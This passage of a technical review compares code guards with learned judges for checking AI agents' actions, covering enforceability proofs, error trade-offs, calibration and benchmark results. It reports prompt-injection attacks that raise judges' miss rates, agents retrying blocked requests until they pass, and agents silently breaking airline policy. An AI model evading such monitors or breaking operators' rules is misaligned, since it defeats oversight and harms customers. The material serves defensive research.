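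In procurement tests by Zhang and colleagues, the gate could refuse a step that was out of order, but it couldn't make the agent carry out a step that was due. Across ten test configurations with the larger Qwen3 model, the agent omitted 68 required steps. In 17 of these cases, the agent received the gate's go-ahead but declined to act. In another 35, the gate's record wrongly showed the step as blocked. In the remaining 16, the agent tried to record the step but gave a wrong code or order number.

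### What the guard has to remember

In a preprint, Ray examines which policies a guard can enforce if its predicates are always right. The guard receives each proposed action and the history of completed ones, and must decide before the action takes effect. It must prevent every violation without altering any run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a guard can enforce exactly those safety properties whose violations it can detect with its available memory.

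One half of the proof shows how to build the guard. The guard updates its record after every action and blocks any proposed action that would complete a violation. This is enough to enforce a safety property, because a run can violate one only by taking some particular step.

The other half shows that a guard can't enforce any other kind of policy. If a policy isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every finite beginning of that run could still have continued in a way that complied. The guard has to allow each action because the run may still turn out to comply, so it allows the whole run, which breaks the policy. Ray shows that the guard can't avoid this by substituting other actions or by deciding at random.

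Rules differ in what the guard must store to enforce them. The revocation rule requires one flag. Checking that a customer has logged in before opening an account requires a flag and the customer's identity. The daily cap requires a running total for each recipient on each day. A guard that can store only a fixed number of names and values, without counters, can't enforce the cap, but one with counters can enforce it for any number of recipients. Each day's total starts at zero, so the guard never has to reset an old one.

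The theorem covers the cap and the revocation rule, but not the rule on personal data, which no predicate checks without error. It also ignores how the agent reacts to a block. An agent that responds to a refused transfer by trying another one still can't exceed the cap, but it may never finish its task.

### Whether a rule can ever fire

A mistake in a set of rules may keep it from ever blocking anything. For example, a rule that blocks transfers of more than $500 and less than $100 will never fire, probably because somebody wrote "and" instead of "or". A program can find this mistake easily. But Ray proves that no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether it can ever block anything, if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and may test whether a counter is at zero.

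The proof relies on an old result that a machine with two such counters and a list of instructions can imitate any computer program. One can therefore write rules that carry out one instruction of a chosen program each time the agent acts, and that block an action only when the program finishes. A tool that could always determine whether the rules ever block an action could also determine whether any given program finishes. No general method can do that, a fact known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

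A guard can still enforce these rules, because it only has to update two counters after each action, which takes almost no time. Many rule sets of this kind are also easy to analyse individually, but no checking tool can give the right answer for all of them.

Ray also describes a restricted class of rules for which such a tool exists. In this class, counters can only go up, each rule can compare a counter only with a fixed number, and what happens to one recipient cannot affect the rules for the others.

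The daily cap fits these restrictions, and two shortcuts make the analysis finite. A total that has passed $500 can never fall back, so the tool can treat all totals over $500 as the same value. If all amounts are in whole dollars, that leaves 502 values, from 0 to "over 500". Recipients don't affect each other, so the tool can check whether any of them could receive too much by following a single imaginary recipient who stands for them all.

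The class excludes some sensible rules, such as a budget that shrinks with each payment and grows with each refund. A single counter for the balance would have to go both up and down. Separate counters for payments and refunds would only go up, but the rule would have to compare them, and Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the original problem. The guard can still enforce this rule, but a company that wants it would have to rely on tests instead of a complete check.

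### The trade-off when a judge decides

For the rule on personal data, the guard depends on a judge that is sometimes wrong. The emails to the courier about Mr Hale showed that moving the threshold exchanges misses for false blocks. Ray uses a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to identify the best possible exchange. Given some evidence about a proposed action, the best rule compares how likely that evidence is under each explanation:

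`block if P(evidence | violation) / P(evidence | permitted) ≥ k`

Lowering *k* makes the guard stricter. Trying every value of *k* gives a curve showing the lowest false-block rate that any guard can achieve at each miss rate with the same evidence, whatever threshold, combination of judges or extra software it uses.

One of Ray's artificial examples gives an idea of the cost. Permitted actions and violations each produce scores in a bell curve of the same width, and the centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart. This is a good judge, since a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted action about 96% of the time. These error rates follow from the two curves:

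| Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.5% | 53% |

As the miss rate falls, each further percentage-point reduction requires blocking more permitted actions. Cutting misses from 20% to 10% means blocking another 6% of permitted actions, or about 0.6% per point, while cutting them from 5% to 1% means blocking another 23%, or almost 6% per point.

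A second judge may help less than expected if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly object to 5% of permitted actions, and the guard blocks an action if either objects. The pair would miss 1% of violations if their errors were independent, but 10% if both missed the same violations. Without knowing how the errors overlap, the operator knows only that the pair misses between 0% and 10% of violations and blocks between 5% and 10% of permitted actions.

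Better evidence is the other way to reduce errors, and Ray tested one kind directly on 123 actions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Each action appeared in two versions with identical wording. The instruction to carry it out came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge that saw only the action would have had to guess where the instruction came from.

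With the context included, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs and ranked the other 15 correctly. A half-billion-parameter judge scored every pair as a tie. So context can supply information missing from the action itself, but only if the model uses it.

This test is easier than real work because the prompt clearly stated where each instruction came from. In a real run, the agent may combine a user's vague request with details from several emails. The results also show only which version in each pair scored higher, and scores could be in the right order within every pair without any single threshold working for all 123 pairs.

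### How misses add up

A miss rate that looks low for one action can still be too high for a long task. Let *q* be the share of the agent's proposals that violate the policy, and β the share of violations that the guard misses. The chance that a given step is a violation and gets through is *q*β, so the chance that nothing bad gets through at that step is 1 − *q*β. If the steps are independent, the chance that this holds for all *H* steps is (1 − *q*β) multiplied by itself *H* times. The chance of at least one violation in the run is therefore

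`risk = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H`

Suppose one proposal in ten breaks the policy and the guard misses 5% of violations. Each step then has a 0.5% chance of a missed violation. The chance of at least one miss is about 5% over 10 steps, 39% over 100 steps, and 92% over 500 steps.

Ray derives this formula only for a fixed rule that acts on each step separately. It assumes that violations are equally likely at every step and that earlier errors and blocks don't affect later ones. Real runs will often break these conditions. If the guard tends to miss the same kind of action, its misses may cluster in a few runs, so fewer runs will be affected. If an agent rewords a blocked request until it gets through, the risk will be higher. However the errors are related, the risk in the example can't exceed 50% (100 steps times 0.5%), as long as the chance at each step is still 0.5%.

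The procurement tests by Zhang and colleagues show roughly how far results can depart from the formula. Their gate used a model at each turn to match the user's request to a step in the project. When requests used the standard wording, the match was always right, and the agent completed every project without error. After another model reworded the requests, the match was right on about 97.6% of turns, and the agent completed only 78% of the projects without error. If the matching errors had been independent and each had ruined a project, only about 35% of projects would have finished 44 turns without error. Many of the mismatches must therefore have been harmless or have occurred in the same projects.

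The formula doesn't describe errors in code very well. If the daily cap is correct and the ledger is accurate, β is zero for that rule however long the run is. A mistranslated cap lets the same violation through every time, but one correction removes the error. A judge's errors are scattered over many sentences, so there is usually no single fault to correct.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold chosen from labelled violations can come with a guarantee. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control. The operator collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the risk for a whole run of *H* steps at or below δ, the operator computes

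`k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down`

and takes the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold. The guard then blocks everything that scores at least that much. If *k* comes out as zero, there are too few examples to support any threshold, and the guard has to block every action.

An operator can easily have too few violations to set a threshold. If the allowed risk is 5%, 19 violations are enough for a single action. For a run of 100 steps, the same risk allows a miss rate of only 0.05% per step, so the operator needs 1,999 violations, far more than the 52 that Anthropic had. The requirement is so high partly because the method allows for every proposal being a violation. If the operator knew that only one in ten would be, and that blocking wouldn't change this, 199 violations would be enough.

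The guarantee also requires future violations to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that a new violation is no more likely than an old one to come at any particular place in the ranking. It holds on average over all the samples that the operator might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses more violations than the target allows.

Ray shows that an operator who calibrates on complete runs can avoid dividing the risk by the number of steps. Future runs as a whole must then resemble the recorded ones. This is hard to ensure if the operator recorded those runs without the guard, because a blocked agent may do things that no recorded run contains.

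An attacker can break the resemblance on purpose. In Ray's tests at a fixed threshold, hostile text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. To keep a guarantee, the operator has to know the maximum amount, η, that such text could add to the miss rate at each step. The limit on the risk over *H* steps then rises from δ to δ + *H*η. If η is one percentage point, the limit exceeds 100% over 100 steps and is useless.

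Ray therefore concludes that calibration on ordinary violations alone doesn't provide security against attackers. The operator can lower the target to leave room for the attack, but must first prove an upper limit on η, and trying a few attacks doesn't prove one. The daily cap and revocation rules avoid this problem because their predicates don't read the text that the attacker controls.

### Ray's tests of real judges

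Ray had 23 judges score 132 short texts from AgentDojo (97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals of planted instructions). Each judge's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen permitted item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. The sample was too small to show that any judge was better than Ray's reference model, Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model with an AUC of 0.813.

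Ray then calibrated the judges on half of the texts and tested them on the other half. With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, the guard using Gemma missed 1% but blocked 78% of permitted tasks. With a target of 5%, there were too few violations to set a threshold for any of the 23 judges, so every guard blocked everything.

These figures probably understate how well judges perform. The judges were given instructions without any history, rather than tool calls from a run. Some of the planted goals look harmless and are violations only because of their source, which the judges weren't given. On a separate set of 60 tool calls that Ray put together, the same Gemma model had an AUC of 0.997. A 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the same 10% target missed about 6% of the violations in that set and blocked only 3% of the permitted calls. These results are probably too favourable,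 because the set is small and its violations may be unusually obvious. The two tests show that the share of permitted calls a judge must block to achieve a low miss rate depends heavily on what information it is given and how obvious the violations are.

The more realistic experiment tested judges on a working agent. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted 949 combinations of an AgentDojo task and a planted instruction, first without a guard and then with each of two guards.

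| Guard | Successful attacks | Calls stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. A guard that stopped 78% of calls at random would also have reduced the number of successful attacks, from 45 to about 10 if each attack needed one call. The judge had some ability to tell calls apart, since the agent kept about 71% of its completed tasks while only 9% of the attacks succeeded. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so the judge provided no benefit. It stopped 85% of calls there and reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

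This model also mostly failed to detect whether an instruction came from the user. The larger judge detected this in nearly every pair but had less effect on attacks here. The experiment can't show which judge is better because the two guards used different thresholds. Other settings might have worked better for both.

Gemma did no better in a smaller test with the agent running. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it stopped 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, and completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%. A reasonable score on separate texts therefore poorly predicted the guard's performance in a run.

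Blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Ray repeated 389 of the combinations and compared each one with and without the guard. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, 29 succeeded only without the guard and 22 only with it. Some variation would occur anyway, but Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the guard to agents that took a different route after a block.

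Ray proves that no amount of testing without the guard can predict this effect in general. Two agents can behave identically when nothing stops them, and a judge can make the same errors on both, but after a block one gives up and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs more blocking to keep it safe, and the difference can only be discovered by blocking something.

A small worked model shows that a guard can block fewer permitted proposals at the same risk if it takes earlier blocks into account. The agent gets one retry after a block. The judge gives every retry the same low score, but the retry is a violation in 60% of cases if the first proposal looked dangerous and in only 2% if it looked safe. To keep the risk at 5%, a guard with one fixed threshold has to block an average of 1.14 permitted proposals per run, while a guard that also uses the first proposal's score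 has to block only 0.55. Ray invented these numbers, but the advantage would apply to any agent whose first attempt helps predict its second.

### What would settle the dispute

How much these errors matter depends on how many real rules need a judge. Two of the assistant's three rules are state-decidable, but Ray chose them as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the proportion in an airline's manual or a hospital's privacy policy. For a useful count, several people would need to independently sort the rules in policies that organisations actually use.

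The count would also have to account for how often agents break each rule. Zhang and colleagues compiled the same airline policy into a gate for two models. The gate helped the larger model, but only 3.5% of the smaller model's runs contained a violation that the gate could catch, and the smaller model's results didn't change.

Turning a model's judgement into a hard refusal can make an agent perform worse. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices from the text when a planned action is due, a gate enforced a model's judgement of whether the action was due. With the smaller agent, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, and 17 of those choices were correct. The agent scored 0.55 with this gate and 0.63 with only the plain record of the conversation.

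For the rules that need a judge, researchers would have to measure misses and false blocks on complete runs, with the guard on and set to the threshold an operator would use. Two judges with the same AUC can differ greatly at low miss rates, so reporting AUC isn't enough. Ray suggests stating a concrete target instead, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks for a single decision.

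The two measurements should be considered together, because when code catches more violations, the judge can miss a larger share of the rest. Suppose again that one proposal in ten breaks the policy and the operator accepts a 5% risk of letting any violation through over 100 independent steps. A judge working alone can miss at most 0.5% of violations, so it has to block 53% of permitted actions if its scores follow the bell curves above. If code reliably catches nine out of ten violations and the rest are no harder to judge, the judge can miss 5% of the remaining violations and has to block only 20% of permitted actions.

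## Code guards and learned judges on the same cases

Finding out which kind of guard errs less requires testing both on the same actions under the same rules, because a judge's score depends heavily on which actions the testers chose. Xiang and colleagues built two test sets that allow this when they introduced GuardAgent, the guard that writes and runs new code for each request. Other teams have since tested their own guards on these sets.

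### Hospital requests and web tasks

EICU-AC, the hospital benchmark, contains 316 requests from physicians, nurses and general administrators, of which 162 break the access rules and 154 comply. In one, an administrator asks whether patient 004-79017 has received any diagnoses during the current stay. The agent finds the patient's stay number in one database and uses it to search the diagnosis database. Administrators may not read diagnoses, so the guard should block the request.

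The access rules are partly artificial. Xiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT who should see which data and had medical experts check its suggestions. Where ChatGPT suggested "limited access", the researchers gave physicians and nurses no access and administrators full access, so that enough requests from clinical staff would be forbidden. The test therefore bans nurses from seeing diagnoses, although ChatGPT had suggested limited access. This may explain why one judge wrongly added the diagnosis database to a nurse's permissions, since one would expect a real hospital to let nurses see diagnoses.

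Mind2Web-SC contains 200 tasks for a web-browsing agent, half of which break a rule about the user. For example, only members may shop, and nobody under 18 may book a hotel. Each task comes with an invented profile that lists the user's age and whether they have a driving licence, are vaccinated and are a member. One example task in the guard's instructions is to find a men's T-shirt in size XL and add it to the cart. The guard should stop the agent if the profile lists no membership.

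### The scores

Xiang and colleagues compared GuardAgent with a prompted judge. The judge used the same language model and received the same rules and number of worked examples, but it gave its verdict without writing code. In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) later tested their own guard and newer judges on both sets. Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on the web tasks, using code that a model had written and verified in advance. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

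| Guard | Hospital: accuracy | Misses (of 162) | False blocks (of 154) | Web: accuracy | Misses (of 100) | False blocks (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 157 | 0 | 51.0% | 98 | 0 |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 97.5% | 0 | 8 | 82.5% | 35 | 0 |
| GuardAgent, GPT-4 | 98.7% | 4 | 0 | 90.0% | 20 | 0 |
| Judge, Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 5 | 0 | 80.5% | 37 | 2 |
| GuardAgent, Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 3 | 0 | 93.0% | 6 | 8 |
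| Judge, GPT-4o, no worked example | 97.2% | 0 | 9 | 96.0% | 5 | 3 |
| Judge, GPT-4o, one worked example | 92.1% | 7 | 18 | 99.0% | 1 | 1 |
| AGrail, GPT-4o | 97.8% | 3 | 4 | 98.4% | 2 | 1 |
| VeriGuard, GPT-4o | – | – | – | about 95% | 1 | about 10 |

GuardAgent was more accurate than the judge using the same model in all four comparisons shown here from Xiang and colleagues. Its lead on the hospital requests was only four cases with GPT-4 and two with Llama 3.3, which could easily be chance. Its lead on the web tasks was larger, at 15 and 25 cases.

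Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between types of error. With GPT-4 on the hospital requests, all eight of the judge's errors were false blocks, while all four of GuardAgent's were misses. A hospital that cares most about confidentiality might prefer the judge, despite its lower accuracy. But if only 50 of 1,000 requests were forbidden, the same error rates would produce about 49 false blocks from the judge and about one miss from GuardAgent.

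Xiang and colleagues give both GuardAgent and the judge a score of 100% for preserving the agent's performance on permitted requests. They count false blocks against this score, so 100% can't be right for the GPT-4 judge, which blocked some permitted hospital requests. It also can't be right for GuardAgent with Llama 3.3 on the web tasks, where the published precision implies eight false blocks.

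### Two weak opponents

Llama Guard's scores near 50% show little about learned judges in general, because an administrator's question about a diagnosis isn't the kind of harmful content Llama Guard is meant to detect. It also applied the rules poorly when Luo and colleagues entered them as its safety categories, catching none of the 162 forbidden hospital requests and only 13 of the 100 forbidden web tasks.

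Xiang and colleagues also tested "hardcoded safety rules", which were instructions added to the agent's own prompt, not a fixed program. The agent therefore had to do its task and check its own access at the same time. With GPT-4, it judged access correctly in 81.0% of hospital requests and 77.5% of web tasks, but it gave correct answers to only 3.2% of the permitted hospital requests. This is evidence for keeping the guard separate from the agent, but not against using fixed code as the guard.

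The comparison doesn't include a fixed program, which would be the obvious choice for the hospital. To read diagnoses, the agent writes code that calls `LoadDB('diagnosis')`. A program could intercept that call, look up the user's role in a table and block it if the role lacks access, without using a language model. It could check columns in the same way, as database software has long done.

### Where the advantage comes from

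Every rule in the two sets can be checked with a lookup. For the web tasks, GuardAgent's code compares one entry in the user's profile with a required value, such as an age of at least 18. But a language model must first identify which rule applies to the task.

One of the printed rules is also inverted. The guard's instructions list `vaccine == false` as the requirement for booking a flight, but according to the accompanying message, unvaccinated users can't book. Code that followed the requirement literally would block vaccinated users instead. GuardAgent handled the flight tasks well, so either the paper contains a misprint or the model corrected the rule.

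A smaller experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests that GuardAgent's advantage may not come from the code. They took 80 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly and invented rules about which answers were allowed. GuardAgent gave the correct number of violations for 74 questions, and a GPT-4 judge did so for 66. One rule forbids choosing an option that shares a word with another option. For the question "What makes someone a nomad?", the options include "have no home" and "have no car". GuardAgent caught the shared words, but the judge missed them.

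But GuardAgent caught them in its written plan, before it produced any code. The code only checked whether the chosen letter was on the plan's list of forbidden letters. All six of GuardAgent's errors also arose during planning, when the model failed to connect a question with a rule. Two of them involved a rule about questions of 15 words or more. A program can count words perfectly, but the model first had to recognize that the rule was relevant. A judge that wrote a similar plan before its verdict might have closed much of the gap.

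### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Xiang and colleagues also measured explanation accuracy, the share of forbidden requests that the guard refused and for which it identified everything forbidden. On the hospital requests, the GPT-4 judge scored 67.9% and GuardAgent 97.5%. The judge refused all 162 forbidden requests but gave a complete and correct reason for only 110.

Several databases share column names, which the judge tended to confuse, and this makes it harder to give a complete reason. If the agent uses the reason to plan its next step, an incorrect one might lead it to drop a permitted query and repeat the forbidden one. An auditor also needs a correct reason to know which data the user tried to reach.

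Much of this gap was specific to GPT-4. With Llama 3.3, the judge's explanation accuracy was 91.4%, against 96.9% for GuardAgent.

### Newer judges on the old sets

The models in Xiang and colleagues' tests date from 2024 or earlier. Luo and colleagues' GPT-4o judge got 99.0% of the web tasks right after seeing one worked example, compared with 90.0% for GuardAgent. However, GuardAgent ran on the older GPT-4, so the judge's higher score may come from its newer model rather than from working without code.

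VeriGuard is a closer match because it also used GPT-4o. It missed about as many violations on the web tasks as the judge with one example, but it made about ten false blocks to the judge's one. Different teams ran the two guards, so their set-ups may have differed in other ways. Still, the judge given explicit rules did better here than code that a model had written from them.

However, the judge's accuracy depended on its prompt. Adding a worked example reduced GPT-4o's errors on the web tasks from 8 to 2 but increased its errors on the hospital requests from 9 to 25. An operator would have needed labelled test cases to know whether the example would help or hurt.

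Luo and colleagues' own guard, AGrail, stores safety checks in ordinary language and revises them as it works. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of a language model retrieves the checks used for similar actions and adds to, merges or rewrites them. Another copy discards those that seem unnecessary and carries out the rest by reasoning or by calling a tool. If any check fails, AGrail blocks the action. For example, if a user asks to rename a folder to `/hello`, a tool can look at the file system and find that `/hello` already exists and might be overwritten.

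With GPT-4o, AGrail roughly matched the judge given one example on the web tasks and the judge given none on the hospital requests. It helped much more when there were no specific rules. Luo and colleagues wrote 100 tasks for a computer-operating agent and gave the guards only general principles, such as protecting confidential information. Judges using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet let through only about half of the harmless actions, while AGrail let through about 96%. The set contains only 27 harmless tasks, but the contrast suggests the judges' good scores elsewhere depended on having explicit rules.

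AGrail's memory makes its decisions depend on what it has seen before. When Luo and colleagues shuffled part of the web set, accuracy with the small model GPT-4o-mini averaged 72.8%, with a spread of 8.3 points between orderings. Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 99.1%, with a spread of 1.2 points.

### Rules with weights

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines judges and code differently. GPT-4o extracts individual policies from a document and translates them into logical rules made up of predicates. It then splits up vague rules, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they restrict. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and uses searches of the history, content filters and small trained models to determine whether each predicate is true. Generated code then checks which rules the action breaks.

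The final decision doesn't treat every broken rule as decisive. Each rule has a weight, learned from labelled or simulated examples, and ShieldAgent compares two possibilities, taking the action and not taking it:

```
score(possibility) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)
allow if P(act) - P(do not act) >= ε
```

Each probability is one score divided by the sum of both. Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer's record without the confirmation that a rule requires, and no other rule applies. If the rule's weight is 2, the scores are 1 for deleting and about 7.4 for not deleting. The probabilities are 12% and 88%, for a difference of −0.76. With ε set at −0.2, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion. If the weight were only 0.2, the difference would be −0.10 and the deletion would go ahead, although it breaks the rule.

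Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them could cause many false blocks. With weights, however, ShieldAgent may allow a violation that its own code has detected, so it falls between a pure code guard and a pure judge.

They tested it on recorded runs of a web agent, including 3,110 unsafe runs produced with two kinds of attack. All the guards received the same policy and used GPT-4o. The figures are averages over the two kinds of attack.

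| Guard | Accuracy | False blocks | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o queries per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole policy at once | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Judge, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 |

Asking about one rule at a time helped the judge find violations, but it more than doubled the false blocks, because a single wrong answer can block a run. If the answers were independent, an error rate of about 0.6% per question would produce this many false blocks over 29 questions.

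GuardAgent again had higher accuracy than the judge that read the whole policy, but it had more false blocks and took about nine times as long. On three existing sets of agent tasks, it was ahead by 10 points on one and by 1.5 on another, and slightly behind on the third. Chen and colleagues also connected the guards to a working agent on six websites and measured the share of its successful runs that complied with the policy. This was 45% without a guard, 54% with either GuardAgent or the judge that checked one rule at a time, and 64% with ShieldAgent.

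ShieldAgent had some advantage on the recorded runs because Chen and colleagues designed each attack to violate at least one policy they extracted from the documents. The violations therefore fit the kind of rule that ShieldAgent checks. Real violations may not be covered by any extracted rule.

### Code and questions from one airline policy

*Think Before You Act*, a preprint from October 2026, tests code and a judge separately with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 turned τ²-bench's airline policy into code that checks facts that can be determined from the records, such as the hours since a booking, and questions for the decision model Kev. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on 50 tasks, the success rate was 50.0% without a guard, 57.1% with Kev's questions alone, 68.0% with the code alone and 72.0% with both.

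The code seems to account for most of the guard's effect, but these numbers come from a single run of each version. One task is worth two points, so adding the questions to the code gained two tasks. The complete guard's average varied from 65.3% in one set of three runs to 72.0% in another. The compiler's instructions also ruled out questions that require calculation, so the test compares two parts designed to work together and doesn't show how well a judge alone would apply the whole policy.

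Higher task success doesn't show that a guard's verdicts are correct either, because an agent may improve simply because a block makes it reconsider. Random blocks helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the real guard did, but blocking every database change once, whether the change was right or wrong, did not improve GPT-4.1's results.

In a separate check on 260 labelled calls, Kev caught 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. The false-block rate is very low, but the guard acts only when Kev is almost certain of a violation, and it misses about two-thirds of the incorrect calls. Kev couldn't reasonably have caught all of them, because 42 went against what the user had asked for in ways the compiled questions didn't cover.

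The preprint reports that the code raised false alarms on 1.4% of correct calls. The first version's rate was 11.3%, partly because it made mistakes such as treating an error message as a customer record. Claude repaired the code after reviewing examples of flagged calls. Without a matching miss rate for the code, we can't tell whether the code or the learned judge was more accurate.

### Time and money

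Whether a code guard is faster than a learned judge depends on when the code is written. AgentSpec's stored predicates run in milliseconds. GuardAgent writes its code during the run, and Xiang and colleagues found it slower than their GPT-4 judge. Each round of debugging added 15 to 18 seconds, although most programs didn't need any.

Judges have also become cheap compared with the agents they check. In *Think Before You Act*, Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task and GPT-4.1 as a judge $0.0231. The agent's own use of GPT-4.1 comes to roughly $0.13 per task at the listed prices, so Kev added about 1% to the cost and the GPT-4.1 judge about 18%. Kev's largest version took 2.7 seconds per request on one graphics processor handling four requests at once, while two general-purpose models of similar size took 4.0 and 6.1 seconds. All the judges worked alongside the compiled code, and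 the more expensive ones didn't produce consistently better results.

These estimates leave out the cost of compiling the policy and assume the graphics processor is always busy. The cost of writing and reviewing code soon becomes small per call for an airline that handles thousands of cancellations a day, but an assistant whose permissions change with each request may never save enough to cover it.

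### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use a real policy that includes both rules that code can check by lookup and rules that depend on meaning, and would report the results for each kind separately. The code would have to be finished before the test, as it would be in practice. A programmer should write one version of the code, and the same language model that acts as the judge should write another, so that the advantage of a better model isn't mistaken for the advantage of a better method. The judge should have access to the same records as the code and be allowed to reason step by step before it answers.

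The testers would also need to compare misses at the same false-block rate, because a stricter judge will always catch more forbidden calls. They could, for example, set the judge's threshold so that it blocks as many permitted calls as the code does. Changing one rule halfway through the test would show how long each guard takes to update and whether the change introduces new errors.

The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. The GPT-4 judge caught all 162 forbidden hospital requests, but a judge that misses almost 2% of violations in the long run would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that a guard misses fewer than one violation in a thousand, it would have to catch all of about 3,000 test violations.

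## What a block does to the agent's task

A block protects the records, but the user still wants the task done. Guards can make an agent safer but less useful, as people often say, but they can also help it complete tasks. AgentSpec's rules stopped the household robot from completing a few of its safe tasks, and learned judges lowered task completion when Ray reran 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. But Reddy and colleagues found that code guards raised an airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

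A block can help or hurt the agent's task, depending on which call it stops. Blocking a necessary and permitted step can only hurt, while blocking a call that would have ruined the task gives the agent another chance. A guard should therefore help most when an agent often makes calls that would ruin the task but can find another way after a refusal.

### Violations that raise no error

The booking tools in τ²-bench's airline tasks don't enforce the airline's rules, so the model has to apply them. If the agent cancels an ineligible ticket, the tool reports success, and the agent may tell the customer that everything is in order. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent policy violation.

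The 78% of failures that raised no error presumably include runs in which the agent failed to make a required change, so guards against forbidden changes could prevent only some of these failures.

An error message would at least prompt the agent to try something else, or show the operator which runs to repeat. Without one, the operator can't tell which runs failed. The unguarded gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of its runs but solved only 8.0% of the tasks on all five attempts, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

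Reddy and colleagues wrote four guards for these tools:

| Guard | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| `cancellation_eligibility` | Cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already taken |
| `baggage_allowance` | Baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy |
| `passenger_count` | Any change to the number of passengers on a booking |
| `must_read_before_write` | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't looked up in this session |

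Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance, and now claims to have booked it this morning. The agent accepts the claim and calls `cancel_reservation`, since the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Before the tool runs, the guard reads the booking time in the database, finds that 72 hours have passed, and checks that no other grounds for cancellation apply. It then blocks the call and sends the agent the reason, and the booking stays as it was.

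These details are invented, but one of the benchmark's tasks also involves a false claim about time, made to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The guarded agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while unguarded agents did so in at most 1 of 16. The guard had no extra information, since the agent could have read the same booking time.

The correct outcome here is that the ticket remains valid, so after the block the agent only has to accept the refusal to complete the task. Other tasks require the agent to find a permitted alternative, which is harder.

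### The airline results

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times with and without the guards. They then repeated the gpt-4o-mini test with 15 new runs per task.

| Agent | Success without guards | Success with guards | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, first test | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
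| gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The guards also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. The gpt-5.2 result is weaker evidence because nobody has replicated it and its interval almost reaches zero. Although gpt-5.2 is a stronger model, the guards still blocked at least one call in 43 of its 250 runs.

If the guards caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they blocked something. With gpt-4o-mini, the guarded agent had 31 more successful runs than the unguarded one, and 25 of these were on the 26 tasks with a block. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The other six were spread over the remaining 24 tasks and could easily be chance. The pattern was similar for gpt-5.2, whose success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the tasks with a block and fell slightly on the others.

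This is good evidence that the blocks made the difference, although gpt-4o-mini still failed two-thirds of its runs on the tasks where blocks occurred. In one task, it repeatedly met the same refusal, never found a permitted plan, and failed all five times. gpt-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which guards fired.

The main weakness of the study is that Reddy and colleagues tested the guards on the same 50 tasks they wrote them for. The replication used new runs of those tasks, so it rules out luck in the original runs but doesn't show how the guards would handle new requests. The gain also depends on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points on eight tasks selected for their many silent violations.

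They also didn't test whether stressing the same rules in the prompt would have helped as much. They argue that it couldn't have prevented the false booking time, because the agent already knew the rule but was wrong about a fact. But an instruction to take booking times only from the database might have worked.

### A guard that is reliably wrong

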